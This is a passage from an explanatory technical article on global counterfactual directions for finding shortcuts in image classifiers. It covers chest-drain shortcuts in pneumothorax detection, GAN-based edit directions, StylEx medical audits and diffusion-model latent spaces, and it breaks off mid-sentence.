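# Global counterfactual directions: summarizing an image classifier's shortcuts across a whole dataset

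## Counterfactual images, edit directions and classifier shortcuts

A global counterfactual direction is a single edit that changes an image classifier's prediction on most of the pictures in a dataset. Researchers look for such edits to find out what a classifier relies on, and especially whether it relies on something it should ignore. The name comes from *Global Counterfactual Directions*, by Sobieski and Biecek (2024), but people were already making counterfactual images one at a time and steering image generators along fixed directions.

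An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score. With two classes, one score is enough. A score above zero means yes, a score below zero means no, and the inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. (Many classifiers then convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5.) Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels people have given to a large collection of pictures. It rewards correct answers regardless of which part of the picture they are based on. In this line of work, the classifier under examination is called the target classifier.

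### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed often had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did.

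The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen picture with the condition higher than a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Cases without a drain are untreated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the classifier did worst on the cases where a hospital would most need it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) later found that performance also dropped on a second collection, CheXpert, when images with drains were removed.

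*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as one in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. For example, drains are correlated with collapsed lungs because hospitals use them as treatment, and this is harmless until a classifier's score for collapsed lungs starts to depend on drains. Relevance depends on the task, so a drain is a relevant feature for a classifier meant to detect drains.

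A model can learn a shortcut even when a proper feature is available. Steinmann and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective prevents this, and that the shortcut is often the simpler pattern. The shortcut may even predict the training labels better when the relevant feature is noisy. For example, a tube is a crisp line, while a small collapse may be only a faint edge.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove a shortcut by itself. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) notes that two groups of pictures can differ in more ways than the one an auditor is testing. For example, doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse than a small one, and a large one is easier to see. That explanation fits less well with *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which found higher confidence on pictures with drains even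 when the lung had not collapsed.

A better test is to change only the drain, which Weng and colleagues tried to do with an image generator. They trained classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Then they added drains to test pictures that lacked them and erased drains from the others. Adding a drain raised the average confidence of the classifier trained on the 100% set by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the 75% set and 0.02 for the 50% set. Erasing a drain had much less effect, at most 0.04. This kind of test works even when the test set has the same bias as the training set, which makes ordinary accuracy look fine. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) also stresses this advantage.

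Newer models have the same problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where both were present or both were absent. On images with only one of the two, its AUC was 0.23, well below chance, because the network tended to rate healthy lungs with drains as more likely to have pneumothorax than collapsed lungs without drains. Classifiers built on large pretrained medical image models did better overall, but one of them was still overconfident on images with drains.

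All of these checks start from a suspicion about drains, and most need labels showing which images contain one. Those labels can be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined five X-rays by eye and found that three contained a drain despite the label "no drain". People also can't label a shortcut they haven't thought of. Counterfactual images offer a way to start from the classifier rather than from a suspected shortcut.

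### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of a picture, close to the original, on which the target classifier gives a different answer. Comparing the two should then reveal what mattered. Sobieski and Biecek write the search for such a copy as the minimization of a counterfactual loss:

L(x′) = f(x′) + λ · s(x, x′)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the edited copy, and f(x′) is the target classifier's score on the copy. By convention the original has a positive score, so lowering f(x′) past zero changes the classifier's answer. The term s(x, x′) measures how different the two pictures look. Researchers mostly use LPIPS, a measure that closely tracks human judgments of similarity.

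The number λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized. With λ at zero, the copy can become any picture with a low score. With a very large λ, the best copy is almost identical to the original, and the classifier's decision doesn't flip. Wachter and colleagues proposed an earlier formula in 2017 that sets a desired score y* and minimizes λ(f(x′) − y*)² + δ(x, x′), where δ is again a distance. Under this formula, there is no benefit in pushing the score past y*.

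Besides having a low loss, the edited copy has to look like a real picture, and the change has to mean something to a person, because noise too faint to notice can also flip a classifier.

Even a good counterfactual image is evidence about only one picture. Suppose the edited copy of an X-ray has a paler drain and a slightly different lung edge. Together, these changes were enough to flip the classifier's prediction for this patient, but the pair of images doesn't show whether the drain or the lung edge moved the score. Weng and colleagues warn that a counterfactual image can include the shortcut among its changes without clearly indicating it. A different edit might also have flipped the prediction. On other pictures, the classifier might respond to drains weakly or not at all, perhaps because it uses them only where the lung is hard to read.

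*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) therefore classes counterfactual explainers as local methods, which explain individual decisions, rather than global methods, which describe the model's general behavior. Each counterfactual image comes from a separate search, and nothing makes the resulting edits comparable, even if one makes thousands of them to look for a common element. Applying the same edit to every image would make the edits comparable.

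### Latent codes and edit directions

To make the same edit to every picture, one can change a more abstract description of each picture instead of its pixels, since lungs and faces vary in size and position. A generative model is a program that produces new pictures resembling those in its training set. Many such models make each picture from a latent code, which is a list of numbers (often 512 of them). A small change to the code produces a small change in the picture. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the code normally starts out as random numbers, so editing an existing photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it.

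In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) took GANs that generate faces, scored the faces for an attribute such as smiling, and fitted a flat boundary between the codes of faces with the attribute and the codes of faces without it. For the five attributes they tried, these boundaries correctly sorted between 75% and 90% of a large random sample. The vector n perpendicular to the boundary is an edit direction. Replacing a code z with z + αn gives the face more of the attribute when the step size α is positive and less when it is negative, and the same n works on different faces. Very large steps also change the face into a different person's.

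Directions can also be entangled, meaning that they change several meaningful features at once. For example, old people wear glasses more often than young people do, so a direction for age may add glasses along with wrinkles. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting from the age direction n₁ its projection onto the glasses direction n₂, which leaves n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. This requires knowing n₂, so it helps only with features that somebody has already named.

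Nothing described so far involves a target classifier. To test a direction d on one, we add d to the latent code of every image, decode the results, and run the classifier on them. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, and d is a global direction if the class changes for most images. The step size may differ between images. Sobieski and Biecek try several evenly spaced step sizes on each image and keep the one with the lowest counterfactual loss.

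*GLOBE-CE* (2023) had already used the same scheme outside image classification. It adds one vector to every input at a range of scales, and judges the vector by how many predictions it flips and how large a change that takes. For images, much of the later work depends on diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. These models gained an editable code of this kind in 2022 and 2023.

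### A worked example with two features

A high flip rate proves less than it seems to, and an example small enough to compute by hand shows why.

Suppose each picture has just two features. The true cause c is +1 if the lung has collapsed and −1 if it has not. The shortcut s is +1 if there is a drain and −1 if there is none. (This s is unrelated to the distance s(x, x′) above.) The target classifier computes f = c + 2s, which gives the drain twice the weight of the true cause, and predicts "collapsed" when f is positive.

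A collapsed lung with a drain, at (1, 1), scores 3. For a given amount of change, the score falls fastest when c and s decrease in proportion to their weights, one unit of c for every two of s. Subtracting 0.6 from c and 1.2 from s therefore leads to the nearest point on the boundary, (0.4, −0.2), where the score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

Minimizing the counterfactual loss gives exactly the same point, (0.4, −0.2), when squared distance measures the difference and λ = 5/6. Any smaller λ moves the copy further along the same line and over the boundary. A person comparing the two pictures would see a partly healed lung and a mostly faded drain.

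| Picture (c, s) | Score | Steepest edit meets the boundary at | Score after reversing s alone | Score after reversing c alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (0.4, −0.2) | −1, flips | 1, no flip |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (1.2, −0.6) | 3, flips | −3, no flip |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1.2, 0.6) | −3, flips | 3, no flip |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | (−0.4, 0.2) | 1, flips | −1, no flip |

All four kinds of picture can be edited along the same line, in one direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. A step slightly past the boundary flips every picture, so the flip rate is 100%. But changing only the drain is enough to flip them all, while changing only the lung flips none.

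Swapping the weights gives a sounder classifier, 2c + s. Its steepest edit takes (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.4), which again changes both features and flips all four pictures. This time reversing c alone flips every picture, while reversing s alone flips none. A classifier that ignores drains, f = c, also has a 100% flip rate along its steepest direction. For any score of the form f = w · x, moving from x to x − tw lowers the score by t‖w‖², so a long enough step always crosses the decision boundary. The flip rate along the steepest direction is therefore the same for a classifier with a dangerous shortcut and for one with none.

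The flip rate also depends on step size. Reversing c flipped nothing because c stayed between −1 and +1. Lowering c below −2 flips the picture that began at (1, 1) with no other change, but no lung in the dataset has a c that low. A flip rate is therefore of little use without a limit on step size.

Deep networks are not linear, so the steepest direction can vary from image to image. Finding a single direction that flips the classifier's answer for nearly a whole dataset is therefore informative, because it shows that the answer depends consistently on whatever the direction changes. Which of the changed features is responsible remains unknown.

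The network that Kina and Petersen trained looks rather like the toy classifier c + 2s. The toy classifier ranks pictures perfectly where lung and drain agree (an AUC of 1) and exactly backward where they disagree (an AUC of 0). The network's AUCs were 0.995 and 0.23. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for pictures with and without drains, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of test picture, so the original scores already contained information about the lung. A real classifier can therefore have a severe shortcut and still use the true cause, and an edit that changes both features may accurately show what the classifier uses.

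A feature can also appear in a counterfactual when the classifier isn't using a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) analyzes a problem in which one measurement contains the class signal plus noise, and another contains only related noise. The noise measurement has no statistical relation to the class, but the best possible classifier uses it to cancel the noise in the informative measurement, so the nearest counterfactual changes both. It would therefore be wrong to read the edit as a list of features associated with the disease.

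Reversing one feature at a time worked in the toy example because c and s were separate variables. Real images have no such variables, so an image generator has to make the edit. The generator can reproduce correlations in its own training data, and Weng and colleagues caution that an edit aimed at the shortcut may then also alter the signs of disease. To limit this, they trained the classifier that steers the edit on diseased cases only and confined the changes to a small region.

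Researchers studying global directions have therefore had to solve three problems, and have done so gradually. The first is how to find a single direction that flips the classifier's predictions across a whole dataset, when each counterfactual search deals with only one image. The second is how a person can interpret that direction, since it may change several features at once, and different features in different images. The third is how to test that interpretation on the target classifier with an edit that changes the suspected feature and as little else as possible.

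## 2019 to 2021: testing classifiers with directions in GAN latent spaces

A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a latent code into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. Training continues until the generator's pictures are hard to tell from photographs. By 2019 GANs could generate convincing faces, and researchers began feeding edited faces to classifiers to see which edits changed the prediction.

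### Labeled attributes and a smile classifier

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, examined a classifier that detects smiles. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, and it was 89.3% accurate. It misclassified 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, but only 12.3% of those without it. As with chest drains, comparing two groups is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on makeup than adding makeup to the same face would be.

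Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA faces, with latent codes of 128 numbers, and then an encoder, a network that estimates the code behind a given picture. For each attribute, they fitted a boundary between the codes of 800 faces with it and 800 without it, and took the edit direction d from that boundary as Shen and colleagues had. Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so the makeup direction, for example, might also have added a smile. To prevent this, Denton's team gave both groups the same share of smiling faces.

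Their main measure, score sensitivity, is the average change in the classifier's output:

S(d) = average over z of [ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

Here G is the generator and f is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1. A second measure replaces the score with the classifier's yes-or-no answer. It averages signed changes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of faces flip to "smiling" and another 10% flip away from it, the measure is zero, even though 20% of faces flipped. The team therefore also counted flips in each direction separately.

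The smile classifier's score changed roughly in proportion to the step size along several of the directions, and it changed most for faces already near the decision boundary. In many of the examples whose label flipped, the edit did not visibly change the mouth. To check that the classifier behaved sensibly on generated faces, Denton and colleagues also picked random codes on the lines between pairs of smiling faces, and the classifier labeled 98% of the resulting pictures as smiling.

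They were cautious about this result because the makeup direction was entangled with other attributes. Moving along it sometimes changed the hair or added or removed a beard, and the classifier might have been responding to those changes. They proposed showing people pairs of pictures and asking which attributes had changed, but left that experiment to future work. They also chose not to build a direction for CelebA's "Male" label, partly because it would only change a bundle of correlated features.

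This method can only test attributes that somebody has labeled, so an auditor has to think of an attribute, such as makeup, before building a direction for it.

### Searching for an attribute nobody has named

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, let the classifier determine the direction. They still represented an attribute as a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in the latent space, with a perpendicular vector w, but they fitted it without labels for the unknown attribute. Starting from a random boundary, they projected a latent code onto it and generated a row of pictures at evenly spaced steps along w. The classifier then gave each picture a probability p. If w represents something that matters to the classifier, these probabilities should differ from one picture to the next, so Li and Xu minimized

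L_V = −log( average of |p(i+1) − p(i)| )

where i numbers the pictures in the row. Gradient descent adjusts the boundary and leaves the generator and the classifier fixed.

On its own, this loss has an obvious and useless solution. For a classifier of perceived gender, the direction that changes the output most may simply be the one that turns men into women. Li and Xu therefore added a penalty for overlap with the direction w_t of the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect, and with the directions w_k of any biases the auditor already knows about:

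L_⊥ = w · w_t + Σ w · w_k

The paper writes the penalty with plain dot products, but it presumably has to act on their magnitude, because a large negative dot product means as much overlap as a large positive one. The total loss is L_V + λL_⊥, with λ set to 10 or 100.

The toy classifier c + 2s, where c is the collapsed lung and s the drain, shows why this is an advance. If w_t points exactly along c, the perpendicular direction is s, and moving one unit along it changes the score by 2. The change is 1 for the sounder classifier 2c + s and 0 for a classifier that ignores drains. The flip rate along the steepest direction was 100% for all three, so the change in score that remains after excluding the true cause is much more informative.

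However, the measure depends on an accurate w_t. If w_t is fitted on pictures in which collapsed lungs and drains nearly always occur together, it will point close to (1, 1). The perpendicular direction will then be close to (1, −1), which worsens the collapse while removing the drain. Moving one unit in that direction changes the score by about 0.71, up or down, for all three classifiers, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

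Li and Xu anticipated this objection. They argued that their penalty is soft, so it permits some overlap, and that the generator's training data may not share the classifier's correlations. They also retrained their generators on data as skewed as the classifier's, and their results hardly changed.

Those results were already weak. Li and Xu built 480 test cases from two sets of simple images, small photographed toys and drawn shapes, and trained each classifier on data skewed so that a second attribute matched the target 90% of the time. They then measured the cosine between the direction they found and the true direction of that second attribute, ignoring its sign, so a perfect match would score 1. The average was 0.23 for the toys and 0.17 for the shapes, while a random direction in these 10-dimensional latent spaces scores about 0.26 on average. The method did avoid the target attribute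 better than its competitors, which Li and Xu's main measure also counts.

Nobody knew the true bias of the face classifiers, so the reference was the direction for whichever of four familiar attributes (age, smile, eyeglasses and pose) changed the output most. With 512 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.035. The average scores were 0.06 and 0.17 for two face datasets, and the best single result was 0.28, which is still an angle of about 74 degrees from the reference.

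The pictures are more persuasive than the cosine similarities. After Li and Xu excluded all four familiar attributes, the search produced directions that looked like lighting and like baldness or hair length. For classifiers of everyday objects and scenes, it found the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the number of beds in a bedroom. An auditor might well not have thought of these attributes. Ten people who didn't know which method had made the pictures tried to name the attribute. In one of the four face experiments, 68% of their answers were baldness or hair length. In another, the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude.

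Many of these edits didn't flip the classifier's prediction. One gender classifier's confidence, for example, fell from 1.00 to 0.90. Li and Xu argue that such changes still matter where a system ranks pictures or uses a stricter threshold than 0.5. That is reasonable, but confidence changes are a different kind of evidence from a flip rate. Their method also returns one direction at a time, and that direction can be entangled, as when lighting changed together with beards.

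### StylEx: a generator trained around the classifier

The methods above used existing generators. If a generator can't produce a detail that the classifier uses, no direction in its latent space will reveal it. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with StylEx, a system that trains a new generator specifically for the target classifier.

They built it on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts each latent code into a long list of style values, which control the layers of the generator. The space of these lists is called StyleSpace. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had recently found that a single coordinate of StyleSpace often controls a single visible feature. Each coordinate is therefore a ready-made edit direction that is less likely than most to change several features at once.

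In StylEx, an encoder E turns a picture x into a latent code. The system appends the classifier's output C(x) to that code, converts the result into style values, and generates a copy x′ of the picture. Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual GAN loss, which rewards pictures that the discriminator takes for real.
- L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the mapping from codes to pictures smooth.
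- L_rec rewards a faithful copy. It adds up the difference in pixels, the LPIPS distance, and the difference between the codes E(x′) and E(x).
- L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is zero when the classifier gives the copy exactly the same probabilities as the original.

The last term matters most here. A generator can produce a convincing image of a retina but leave out a tiny lesion, because the lesion hardly affects the other losses. But if the lesion changes the classifier's output, leaving out the lesion raises L_cls. The classifier doesn't change during this training.

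The next step is a search called AttFind. Suppose we want to know what makes a classifier favor "dog" over "cat". AttFind works as follows:

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier does not label as dogs.
2. For every picture, raise and then lower each StyleSpace coordinate by itself, and record how much the classifier's score for "dog" changes.
3. Average the changes over all the pictures. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
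4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Remove the pictures on which that edit had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Because of the averaging, the method searches over a dataset for an edit that works on many pictures. The removal step makes later coordinates account for pictures that earlier ones didn't explain. For a classifier of perceived age, the top coordinate added or removed glasses. For cats and dogs, the top coordinates included ones that controlled eye shape, whether the mouth was open or closed, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped.

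Changing one coordinate at a time comes close to the useful test in the toy example, reversing the drain while leaving the lung alone. Glasses are correlated with age but don't define it, so an age classifier that responds to them probably has a shortcut. However, the coordinate may change more than the glasses.

### How many pictures flipped

To measure the combined effect of the top coordinates, the StylEx team changed up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 random images per classifier. They compared StylEx with two variants that used an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One variant used the same search as StylEx. The other, based on the work of Wu and colleagues, chose the coordinates whose values differed most between the two classes.

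| Classifier | StylEx | Classifier left out of GAN training | Coordinates chosen by class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns compare AttFind, which chooses coordinates by their effect on the classifier, with choosing them by how much they differ between the classes. On faces, AttFind flipped the classifier's decision for more than five times as many pictures.

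In the retina row, the classifier was the same in every column, yet the share of flipped pictures went from 0% to 100% when the generator changed. The GAN trained without the classifier drew only healthy retinas, so there was no disease to add or remove. A flip rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the generator, and a low one may only mean that the generator can't draw the features the classifier uses.

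Cats and dogs differ in many visible ways, and the share for this pair rose from 25% with ten coordinates to 94% with 40. The 25% therefore does not mean that the classifier was hard to influence.

Each of these figures comes from changing up to ten coordinates per picture, and the number needed may vary between pictures, so none of them is the flip rate of a single global direction. *Explaining in Style* shows a leaf on which three edits each had a small effect alone, but together changed the classifier's answer between sick and healthy. This helps explain that one leaf, but it doesn't identify a single feature the classifier relies on everywhere.

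### Could people see what changed?

The StylEx team ran two user studies to test whether people could recognize the edits. In one, participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing, then picked which of two more animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would be right half the time. For the top six StylEx coordinates, participants were right 98% of the time on perceived age, 96% on perceived gender, 93% on cats and dogs, and 92% on leaves. For coordinates chosen by class difference, the figures were 85%, 78%, 65% and 91%, respectively.

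In the other study, new participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. They saw only faces, cats and dogs, which people can describe without expertise. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top age coordinate. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the coordinates chosen by class difference.

These are good results, but people can agree on the most prominent change and still miss a fainter one. If a coordinate adds glasses and slightly roughens the skin, everyone will write "glasses", even if the rougher skin changed the score. *Explaining in Style* also warns that an edit can change the classifier's output without changing the true label, because the classifier may be biased.

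### Doctors examine the attributes

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. Experts interpreted what it found, because few people can name a change in a retina as easily as they can name glasses. The classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors routinely do some of the tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but not others, such as predicting a patient's sex from a retina. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.97.

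The team changed the search in two ways. Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex, age or both, so the team could check whether an edit that changed the main prediction also changed these. They also replaced AttFind's ranking with a filter. They dropped the first 2,048 of StyleSpace's 5,952 coordinates because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They then raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations on 1,000 pictures, producing about 7.8 million edited pictures per classifier. A coordinate passed if it consistently moved the prediction by more than 0.15 on enough pictures, typically about 10% of each class or 20% of one class, which is much easier than flipping the prediction for most of a dataset.

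Across the eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists reviewed 15 of them in detail. These are some of its conclusions:

| Prediction | Edit that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes extending into the lens | Known sign of cataract |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known effect of smoking |
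| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Low hemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounded with sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Change in exposure | Possibly an effect of portable X-ray machines |

Eyeliner is the clearest example of a likely shortcut. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women wear eyeliner more often than men. The same edit also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female, which fits this explanation. The panel said the problem would need fixing before anyone considered using such a model.

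The exposure result is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The results section links abnormality to overexposed, darker images, but the abstract and discussion link it to underexposure. The journal version, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), contains the same contradiction.

A classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays shows how hard interpretation can be. Lower collarbones made it more likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite, because collarbones tend to look higher on portable X-rays, which hospitals take at the bedside. Black patients have higher hospitalization rates, so the panel expected them to have more of these X-rays. In this unusual dataset, however, the front-to-back view typical of portable machines was more common in white patients' images (75.9%) than in Black patients' images (68.9%). This agrees with what the classifier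 did, although Lang and colleagues still call for more investigation.

In a later summary for Google Research, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe four categories for the panel's findings: known associations, known associations that could use more statistical study, new associations, and associations that are probably confounded. They stress that the method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. The edits show that changing a coordinate changes the classifier's output, but not that eyeliner has any medical connection to hemoglobin or that eyeliner was the only thing in the picture that changed.

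Another weakness is how the attributes were selected. One expert in each field chose which ones the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This criterion makes sense in a search for new biology, but it may discard shortcuts, which need not be plausible.

### What stood in the way of wider use

Training one of StylEx's medical generators required a large set of images and eight days on four of Google's TPUv3 chips. The classifier's output is part of the training, so each new classifier needs a new generator, even if the images are the same. An auditor comparing ten versions of a chest X-ray model would have to train ten generators.

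Training the generator also required access to the classifier's internals, because reducing L_cls means passing gradients back through the classifier to calculate how each small change in a generated picture affects the output. Li and Xu's search has the same requirement. A hospital that buys a classifier as a sealed product can usually see only its outputs. Those are enough for Denton and colleagues' measurements, and for AttFind once the generator exists. Sobieski and Biecek later showed that a single image can be enough to find a global direction.

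GANs were also limited in the kinds of pictures they could generate. Lang and colleagues note that StyleGAN works well on standardized pictures such as chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but can perform poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary, as they do in photographs of skin conditions. Li and Xu used a separate generator for each kind of object or scene, and doubted that any generator of the time could produce realistic pictures of complex scenes.

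A person had to look at every direction and name it. The medical panel ran out of time before discussing 27 of its 42 attributes in detail. The experts sometimes saw an animation change but couldn't describe or explain the change. Methods from 2024 and 2025 automatically rank learned directions and describe them in words.

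## 2022 and 2023: diffusion models gain an editable latent space

GANs gave auditors ready-made edit directions, but fitting a real image into a GAN's latent space tended to change the image. An edited X-ray is poor evidence about a classifier if the fitting also moved the patient's ribs. Diffusion models reproduce real images much more faithfully, but at first they had no latent code in which the same vector had the same effect on every image. One research group solved this by training a new kind of diffusion model with an encoder, and another found a usable latent code inside existing diffusion models.

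### From a picture to noise and back

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to estimate the noise. A picture x_0 becomes

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and t is the timestep, which typically runs from 0 (the clean picture) to about 1,000 (almost pure noise). The number a_t, which most papers write as α_t, falls from 1 to nearly 0 and sets how much of the picture survives.

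To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. In a popular version called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), the steps involve no randomness. At each step the network makes an estimate e_t of the noise in x_t, which gives a guess at the finished picture:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e_t) / √a_t

The model then mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before:

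x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · P_t + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · e_t

The same starting noise therefore always produces the same picture. Running the steps backward, with a_(t+1) in place of a_(t−1), is called DDIM inversion. It turns a real photograph into the starting noise x_T that regenerates it. The result is approximate because an exact reversal would need the noise estimate from step t + 1, which isn't available yet. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains that the estimates at adjacent steps are close when there are many steps, so the error stays small.

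In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) tested reconstruction on 30,000 celebrity faces. With 100 steps, the average LPIPS distance between a face and its reconstruction was 0.063. Two ways of fitting the same faces into StyleGAN2 gave 0.168 and 0.114.

The noise x_T is probably a poor latent code for adding edit directions. It has one number for each color channel of each pixel, or 49,152 numbers for a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, and Preechakul and colleagues point out that the original's pixel values heavily influence it. When they blended the noise of two people's photographs, the intermediate pictures kept the overall composition and background colors but resembled neither person. A vector added to x_T acts on fixed positions in the frame, much like a vector added to the pixels themselves, so it's unlikely to line up with the lung or the mouth in every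 picture.

### The diffusion autoencoder

Preechakul and colleagues therefore gave the denoising network a second input. Their diffusion autoencoder, which they first posted in 2021 and published in 2022, trains two networks together:

1. An encoder turns the clean picture x_0 into a semantic code z_sem of 512 numbers.
2. The training program adds a random amount of noise to the picture, giving x_t.
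3. The denoising network receives x_t, the timestep and z_sem, and estimates the noise.
4. The squared error of that estimate, ‖e(x_t, t, z_sem) − ε‖², updates both networks.

The encoder is trained without labels. It improves only by passing on information that helps the denoiser, and 512 numbers are too few to describe fine details such as individual hairs. When the noise is heavy, little of the picture is visible, so the denoiser benefits most from information about broad content, such as the shape of the face and the lighting. The code reaches the denoiser as a set of multipliers, one for each channel of its internal activations. Each multiplier applies to the whole picture, so z_sem has no built-in representation of position.

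After training, DDIM inversion runs the denoiser backward, with z_sem as an input, to produce a noise code x_T that holds the information missing from z_sem. Decoding the two codes together gives an average LPIPS distance of 0.011 from the original, about a sixth of the distance for DDIM alone.

To test what each code stores, Preechakul and colleagues kept a face's z_sem and replaced x_T with random noise. The person remained recognizable, and only small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. The average distance from the original rose to 0.073, still lower than StyleGAN2's. Changing z_sem instead produced a different person.

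Editing uses a linear classifier trained on the semantic codes for each of the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA. The classifier's weight vector w is the edit direction. Editing an image means replacing z_sem with z_sem + αw, keeping x_T the same, and decoding. A smile edit changed the mouth and left most of the picture alone, while an age edit changed many features at once. The linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.891 for classifiers trained on StyleGAN codes, so a linear boundary separated the attributes at least as well as it did in the GAN.

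A long enough step along w must flip the prediction of the linear classifier that w came from, because that classifier's score is linear in the code. This does not guarantee that the step will flip a target classifier, which takes pictures as input rather than codes.

Unlike StylEx, a diffusion autoencoder is trained without the target classifier, so an auditor comparing ten versions of a chest X-ray model needs only one autoencoder. But it also lacks StylEx's penalty for reconstructions that change the classifier's output. If a classifier depends on a tiny lesion, that lesion may end up in the noise code, where edits to z_sem won't change it. Reconstruction alone may also change the prediction. An auditor can check for this by running the classifier on decoded but unedited images, and should count flips relative to those predictions.

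A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good edit, either. Preechakul and colleagues warn that a picture unlike the training data may still decode accurately, because x_T can store so much, even though its codes fall outside the region where edits make sense. In an audit of X-rays from a new hospital, the edited images could be meaningless even if the unedited copies looked perfect.

### A code inside existing models

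Many diffusion models already existed by 2022, and training another one with an encoder is expensive. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for a latent code inside existing models. The denoiser in these models is a U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks the picture into a coarser grid with more channels and then expands it again. The activations of its middle layer, where the grid is smallest, form what the paper calls h-space. This name is unrelated to the h-directions of 2024, which come from a Hessian matrix. In the h-space of one widely used face model, a 256 × 256 pixel picture becomes an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels.

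The idea is to add a vector Δh_t to these activations while the model generates a picture. This changes the noise estimate e_t, which appears in two terms of the DDIM step, and the resulting changes to x_(t−1) nearly cancel. Suppose a_t is 0.5 and a_(t−1) is 0.505, a typical small step. If the noise estimate shifts by Δe, the predicted-picture term moves x_(t−1) by −0.711Δe and the remaining-noise term moves it by 0.704Δe. The net change is −0.007Δe, about a hundredth of the first term's effect.

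Kwon and colleagues avoided this by making the change in only one of the two places:

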